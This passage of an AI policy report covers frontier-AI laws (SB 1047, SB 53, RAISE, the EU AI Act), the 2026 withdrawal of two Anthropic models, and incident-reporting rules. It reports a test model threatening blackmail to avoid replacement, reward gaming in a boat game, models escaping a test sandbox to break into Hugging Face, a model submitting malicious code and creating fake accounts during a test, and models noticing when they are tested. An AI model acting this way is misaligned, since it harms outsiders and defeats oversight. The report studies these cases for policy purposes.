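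A sceptic can object that society has no welfare apart from that of its members. If White patients are worse off because hospitals treat Black patients unfairly, each White patient has suffered a small harm, and the total is still a sum of individual harms. Counting "equality" separately could then count the same loss twice. It could also let a government claim that society has been harmed when it cannot point to anyone who is worse off.

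Smuha's example of election manipulation is harder to break down in this way. Suppose a candidate would have won by 10,000 votes, but targeted messages mislead 8,000 of her supporters into voting for her opponent. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the opponent wins by 6,000. If any one of those 8,000 people had voted for her instead, the opponent would still have won. Adding up each voter's separate effect on the result therefore gives zero, even though the messages together changed who won.

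The sceptic can reply that the new government's decisions will still help or harm particular people. That seems right, so societal harm need not be something separate from harm to individuals. But most of the people affected never received a message, and examining the targeted voters one at a time would not reveal the harm. A court that asks what a system did to the person suing would therefore miss it.

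Courts can also miss harm that is clearly the sum of harms to individuals. The English judges in Ed Bridges's case declined to multiply a slight intrusion by the number of people police had scanned, so they gave little weight even to what Smuha calls collective harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, Lund's analysis for Sweden's trade agency, argues that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and similarly miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

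Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies, since pollution also harms people who cannot prove their own loss. She suggests compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and a right to go to court without showing individual harm. These measures could be useful even if the sceptic is right about what societal harm is. A public body that regularly compared hospitals' risk scores with their patients' illnesses could have found the bias in Impact Pro without any patient complaining. But it would need data on the race, health and medical spending of millions of people, and the opponents of SyRI went to court to stop the Dutch government from combining records on that scale.

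## Laws against AI catastrophes that have not happened

The biased hospital score had put patients at a disadvantage before researchers discovered it. In August 2024, by contrast, California's legislature passed a bill to prevent AI disasters that had not happened and that perhaps no existing model could cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed a weaker law a year later. In June 2026 the federal government forced a company to withdraw two models, without saying publicly that they had harmed anyone. By early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

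### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost over $100 million. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

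Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own.

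Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, technology trade groups and OpenAI opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the bill's critics. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury after industry advice, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. Large majorities then passed the bill even though there was no victim, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

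In his 29 September message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to judging models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would impose the same strict standards on a large model doing basic tasks as on one making critical decisions. He wrote that any approach California took alone "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen he had signed in the previous month against "specific, known risks".

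Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence. He and Newsom may have meant different things by evidence. Nobody could show that a frontier model had caused a catastrophe, and Newsom had said he would not wait for one. Evidence of what the models could do was available in principle, but the companies held most of it. No California law required them to publish it, so a governor who asks for that evidence before regulating needs some way to get it.

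### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose an alternative. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to put these recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

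*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

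- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out much. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides in a year, the deaths would not count, because each would be a separate incident. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it attacked hospitals' computers, the attack would not fit the second category, however many patients died. The law also disregards information that is available in a similar form from sources other than an AI model.

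A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if a model has them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

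When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report certain serious incidents.

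SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false statements about its compliance, but it does not set a safety standard. A company can comply by writing that it rarely uses outside evaluators, if that is true. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

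### What California gave up, and why

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| A written safety plan | Required | Required for large developers |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train such a model | Required | Not required |
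| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached at least $10 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

Industry opposition appears from the documents to be the main reason for the later cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes to Wiener's SB 53 that were meant "to address opposition concerns". The bill lost independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. Its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Another change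 widened the bill's scope, which in July had covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee.

The bigger losses, including the ban on dangerous releases, came between the two bills. Newsom's objection to judging models by their size does not explain these losses, because the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and is no better than SB 1047 at catching a small but dangerous model. The main change was in what developers had to do, which was what the companies had been fighting over. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign over SB 1047.

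California's first chatbot bill, which the legislature passed in the same month as SB 53, lost its requirement for independent audits even though Sewell Setzer's mother testified for it. The requirement returned only in the 2026 chatbot law, which OpenAI supported. In these cases, a bill's strength seems to have depended more on the companies' position than on whether it responded to harm to a particular person.

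The lack of a victim probably still made opposition easier. Companies that fought SB 1047 could say that the danger was unproven, whereas those that fought the chatbot bills had to answer a grieving parent. Newsom's distinction between SB 1047 and bills against "known risks" suggests that this argument influenced him. Legislators also seem less inclined to write bills like SB 1047. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found only a dozen AI safety bills that year, compared with 320 on deepfakes.

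Industry was also divided over SB 53. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it. The law matched much of what the largest companies were already doing, and it required their competitors to do the same.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. According to *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states' legislation, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a narrower test than California's.

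Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 closely. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases. New York did add an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, which California lacks. Within fifteen months, California and New York had both dropped the power to stop a release, in each case after the bill reached the governor. By October 2026, Illinois had also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

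The EU AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach that in less than 12 days. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

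Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Unlike California, which requires developers to do what their own frameworks promise, Europe requires them to reduce the risk whatever they have promised. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

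The EU's definition of systemic risk also covers more than SB 53 does. It has no minimum number of deaths and includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. That could include election manipulation, which is Smuha's example of a societal harm. SB 53 would count election manipulation only if it involved one of the listed acts and reached the threshold.

No individual victim's case prompted these duties. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain them. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed the public what a general-purpose model could do. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

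### What took the victim's place

Robert Williams's arrest showed Detroit which police practices to change. Supporters of SB 53 had no such case, so they relied on several kinds of indirect evidence. The law's three categories (weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control) closely match the dangers experts had warned about and researchers had tested for.

**Expert warnings** came first. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of risks up to "human extinction". Its analysis of SB 53 cites a statement by several hundred experts, including heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Employees may know things the public does not, and they had little to gain from criticising their own industry. But the committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably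 about the danger from rogue AI. Legislators can learn from such warnings that informed people are worried, but get little help from them in deciding what to require.

**Capability tests** are more specific. In an exercise at MIT, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtain instructions for making them. Nobody tried to make one, and there was no comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise does not show how much the chatbots added. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. Someone would still have had to work out how to make and use them.

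Such tests can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a chatbot doubles the chance at every step, the total rises to 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, sixteen times higher. If it helps with only one step, the total merely doubles. A test of that step alone would give the same result in both cases.

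Other tests examine what a model does under pressure. In one, Anthropic told a model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. The researchers had invented the situation, so the test showed that the model could behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use.

**Imagined scenarios** help people picture a danger that figures leave abstract. To explain loss of control, the committee retold Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it floods the workshop. It paired the story with a real experiment in which a system learned to play a boat-racing game. The system drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than winning. A story like this can explain a mechanism well, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster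 is, and listeners may remember the story long after they forget this limitation.

AI companies had already admitted the distant danger in **their own safety policies**. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were publishing such policies voluntarily, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what the companies already claimed to do. This made it hard for them to call the bill unreasonable, and it also meant that each company wrote the rules it would have to follow.

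The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute depended on whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the law, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Companies that expect such disputes have a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

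**Comparisons with other technologies** gave supporters of regulation real victims to cite, since AI had not yet caused a catastrophe. The California Report argued for disclosure by citing tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers had known about harms long before the public did. In the September 2026 essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff wrote that Congress had "failed on social media" by leaving companies to regulate themselves. These comparisons are good evidence that companies may hide what they know, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because regulators could also choose comparisons with technologies whose feared disasters never happened.

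### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of those capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

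Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Defenders use AI for this every day, but an attacker could exploit the same flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models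 could find without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government has not published the directive, and no official account shows that anyone was hurt. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, a report from Amazon apparently prompted the government to act. The article also cited an official who told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger. The government was therefore acting on a hazard, the possibility that unapproved users could use the model's strongest hacking abilities.

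Export control law fits this purpose badly. Under that law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, users had only potential access to answers the model had not yet written, and the Commerce Department's guidance does not treat potential access as a release. A year earlier, the administration had also cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

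According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned the next day. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of government-vetted organisations.

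Critics with different politics described the result similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime that companies could not opt out of. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* said the scheme was voluntary "in name only". It also reported that the administration had finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

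The episode is a partial counterexample to the complaint that governments act only after somebody has been hurt, since officials acted within days of the models' release. But when officials act on a possible harm, there is no injury to examine, so outsiders can judge the decision only by the evidence and the test behind it. In this case they could see neither, and Transformer could not tell whether the government wanted to protect the public or to punish a company it was already quarrelling with.

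### A voluntary accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). A White House task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A year earlier, opponents of SB 53 would not accept outside audits.

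US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill in early June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) wrote that earlier predictions of such an event had often been "shrugged off as hypothetical or alarmist". Some experts had thought policymakers would not act until there was an AI equivalent of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

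The break-in fits Birkland's idea of a potential focusing event, but the victim was a company, and campaigners had no injured person to present. Days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the department considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In an August interview quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill that year.

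Attention did not quickly lead to new laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By December there were three main proposals on frontier models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

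Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

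All three proposals would restore the power to stop a release, which California and New York had given up. The July break-in cannot have prompted Trahan and Obernolte's first draft, which came out six weeks earlier. The break-in may have helped strengthen the later proposals, but so may the June withdrawals, which showed companies and legislators that the government would block models with or without a proper law. In his September essay, Schiff cited experts' warnings and developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents", but no injured person.

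### The case against legislating on forecasts

A person can doubt these laws without believing that AI is safe, because a forecast of a rare disaster gives legislators very little to calculate with. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm. If the chance is 1% a year, the rule prevents $500 million of expected harm, which equals its cost. If the chance is 10%, the benefit is ten times the cost. If it is one in 10,000, the cost is a hundred times the benefit. Experts' estimates of the chance differ by at least that much, so a legislator can justify almost any rule, or no rule, by choosing which experts to believe.

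Past forecasts also give reason for caution. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 looks harmless today. A law based on the fears of 2019 would have regulated fake news articles but might not have covered AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

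Rules written after an injury can draw on an investigation of what went wrong, which is how Detroit knew to write a rule about lineups. Before a catastrophe, nobody knows which safeguard will fail. AEI argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that spends its safety budget complying with an outdated rule may be less safe than one free to follow the evidence.

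Overregulation has statistical victims too. If a safety review delays a model that would have helped scientists find a drug, some patients will die who could have lived, and they will be as hard to identify as the people a safety law saves. In its statement on the veto of SB 1047, CalChamber said the bill would have stifled innovation. Trade groups say this about many bills, but it can still be true.

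Officials who have power over a product without having to show harm may abuse it. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (May 2026), Loesel warned that requiring approval before release would become a political tool, and noted that companies were already submitting models for voluntary tests. A month later, the government withdrew the models of a company it was feuding with, on evidence it did not publish. Supporters of licensing can answer that the government used an export law, not a licensing law, and that a statute with clear tests and a right of appeal would have restrained it. Anthropic itself asked for such a statute. But a licensing law would give a government more room for abuse than an export law does.

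These arguments count heavily against detailed rules and broad discretion, but much less against making companies disclose what they know. Disclosure costs a company little when it has already done the tests, and it produces the evidence that sceptics say is missing. The Assembly committee quoted the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly. SB 53 deals well with the first risk but does little about the second, because it gives the state no power to stop a release, even after an alarming report.

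The case for waiting also depends on being able to learn from mistakes. England could restore its students' grades within days, and Australia could refund false debts, though it could not bring back the people who had died. After an engineered epidemic, a government could still write a good rule, but most of the people it should have protected would already be dead. The arithmetic above expresses that outcome as a sum of money, which is one reason to accept some rules that might never pay for themselves.

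Legislators can rely less on forecasts by deciding in advance which test results would trigger which duties. If a model gave novices no useful help with a weapon, its developer could publish the result and release the model. If it did help, the developer would first have to show that its safeguards worked. Companies' frameworks already work roughly like this, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. The test that Trump ordered in June could provide a common threshold for hacking, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the government applies it consistently to every company.

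## Which events must be reported when nobody has been hurt

To prevent an AI catastrophe, officials need to hear about events that might lead to one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to report certain events, but most of these events have to be reported only once they have caused harm. Suppose thieves copy a model in March, and a buyer uses the copy to attack a hospital in September. If the company has to report the theft, officials get up to six months to warn likely targets. If it has to report only injuries, officials may not learn of the theft until after the attack, and then only if somebody traces the attack to the stolen copy.

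### What counts as an incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
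- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report an event.

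The EU AI Act's term "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have to report such incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

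The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring companies to report fundamental rights breaches involving high-risk systems only when they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. One example is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from certain ethnic backgrounds. On this reading, the developer might not have to report a single wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's, but would have to report a pattern of them.

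Two other definitions have no legal force. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI incident if it causes actual harm and an AI hazard if it is only potentially harmful. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case, includes alleged harms and "near harm" events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and notes that none of the three laws defines the plain word "incident".

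The table uses *near miss* for an event that could have caused harm but did not, which makes it one type of hazard.

| | Must harm have occurred? | Do near misses count? | Are small harms added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, unless a model deceives its developer | Only such deception | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, with the same exception | Only such deception | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Not on their own | Partly, since the scale of a breach matters |
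| OECD | For an incident, yes; for a hazard, no | As hazards | A series of events can be one incident |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes | One entry can cover many harms |

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered broader definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes a draft that would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. That draft also added together the deaths and damage from a whole "scheme, or course of conduct", so a criminal group's separate attacks could have reached the threshold. The final law counts only the deaths and damage from a single incident. In September the committee listed the narrowing of some categories to events that "actually result in harm" among the changes meant to satisfy opponents.

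New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) that would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of their controls. They would have had to report these events even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped this definition of a reportable event when it amended the act to follow California's.

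### A stolen model

Suppose a developer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its best model. The developer has no sign of misuse, but it would be unlikely to see any, because the thief can run the copy on computers the developer doesn't control. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

SB 53 does not require a report, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. Its 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply either, since it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap. California's July draft would have required a report within 15 days. New York's first version would have required one within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which the theft of a very capable model probably would.

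European law is less clear. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to help them comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. But under the code, the act's definitions prevail, and they require a serious incident to cause one of the listed harms. A developer could argue that a theft with no known consequences is not serious harm to property. Reporting the theft would be safer for a signatory, since the code mentions this event by name.

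The OECD would most naturally call the theft a hazard. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm if the public found out about it.

### A million small losses

If a fault in credit-scoring software built on a frontier model made banks overcharge a million borrowers by five dollars each, the total loss would be $5 million, far below the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. Even if each borrower lost $2,000, for a total of $2 billion, the law would not apply, because a pricing fault does not involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model evading control.

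Under the EU AI Act, the developer would have to decide whether the loss was serious harm to property. The Commission's draft says scale and monetary value generally matter, but its detailed tests suit damaged machinery better than overcharged borrowers. One test, for example, is whether a repair costs more than 5% of the purchase price. If the software overcharged mainly people from one ethnic group, the case for reporting it would be much stronger, because the draft gives large-scale discrimination in credit scoring as an example.

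The OECD's definition would cover the overcharging as a series of events that harmed people's property. The AI Incident Database could include it, but only after someone noticed the fault. Small losses can be added up only after someone discovers that they have the same cause, so for diffuse harm, a duty to look for such patterns may matter more than a duty to report them.

### Ten cases and four weaknesses

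Gomez and colleagues looked for gaps like these more systematically, covering regulation as of April 2026. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on AI laws and rules for disease outbreaks, finance and other fields. They then applied the criteria to ten cases, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

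Five of the cases met the criteria for international coordination, two met those for an alert, and three required no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents qualified for an alert. Little harm had occurred, but the researchers who found the database had been able to obtain about 1.5 million access tokens. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

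These results come from a test of the researchers' own criteria. The researchers drew their conclusions about SB 53 and the EU AI Act by comparing those laws with what they learned, and they describe four weaknesses.

The laws require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see only the danger. If a chatbot helps a user make a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but no way of knowing what the user did next. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Their equivalent list covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.

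The laws also assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss harms like the Grok images, each of which might seem too minor to report. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Suppose one faulty update causes thirty outages at a large bank, each affecting 5,000 different customers. No single outage comes near DORA's threshold of 100,000 customers, but together they affect 150,000.

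DORA's approach would be harder to apply to AI. A bank can trace its own outages to one update, but hundreds of companies may build products on the same model. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and developers of other software, none of which sees them all. Somebody, probably a regulator, would have to collect these companies' reports and look for a common cause.

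A third weakness is that some reporting thresholds are hard to monitor and others are too high. A developer cannot easily program its monitoring software to detect a breach of any EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds are easy to measure but so high that they miss moderately serious harm. DORA sets lower thresholds using several measures, including the number of customers affected, whether a disruption lasts more than 24 hours, and whether the cost exceeds €100,000.

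Finally, the laws are written as if every incident has a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, such as psychological harm from chatbots. Always counting such a condition as an incident would create a permanent alert, but never counting it would mean that nobody responds to the harm.

The study's remedy is to monitor the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud. Developers would agree on common categories, measure continuously and report when a figure exceeded a set tolerance. A tolerance based only on change could make a steady harm seem acceptable. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 users every week, and its developer must report only increases of 20% or more. The developer would never have to report, although the chatbot would harm 52,000 people in a year. The proposal also allows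 fixed limits for particular kinds of harm, which would be needed in this case.

The evidence for these conclusions is limited. Ten cases cannot represent every risk, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. They report that neither the deepfake case nor the psychological case reached the required severity in any single category of harm, but that both qualified once they combined the individual harms, so it is unclear how far the outcome depended on their own judgement. They also wrongly treat OpenAI's count of users in distress as a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. The gaps in the laws do not depend on this evidence, because anyone can find them by reading the definitions.

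### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a near miss. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

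SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would probably not have required Anthropic to report the test. Nobody was injured, and the laws make an exception to the injury requirement only for deception aimed at the developer, whereas this deception was aimed at an outsider. The first version of the RAISE Act might have covered the test, because its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". That would have depended on what the testers had asked for and whether the episode demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

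The EU AI Act would probably not have covered it either, because no listed harm occurred. Signatories to the Code of Practice report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, but it is doubtful that an attempt with no harmful result counts as a serious breach. They must provide data on near misses only when the near misses appear connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. The OECD would call the test a hazard, and the AI Incident Database could include it as a near harm.

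None of these laws clearly required anyone to disclose the test, but the institute and Anthropic both published accounts of it. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This suggests that the attack did not happen simply because the model mistook a real project for part of the test.

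Investigators can seldom recreate a near miss between two aircraft, but they can run an AI model through the same situation hundreds of times, so a single report of an AI near miss can yield an estimate of how often the model behaves dangerously. However, newer Claude models, which attacked less often in the institute's replays, also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently outside a test.

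### What other industries learned from near misses

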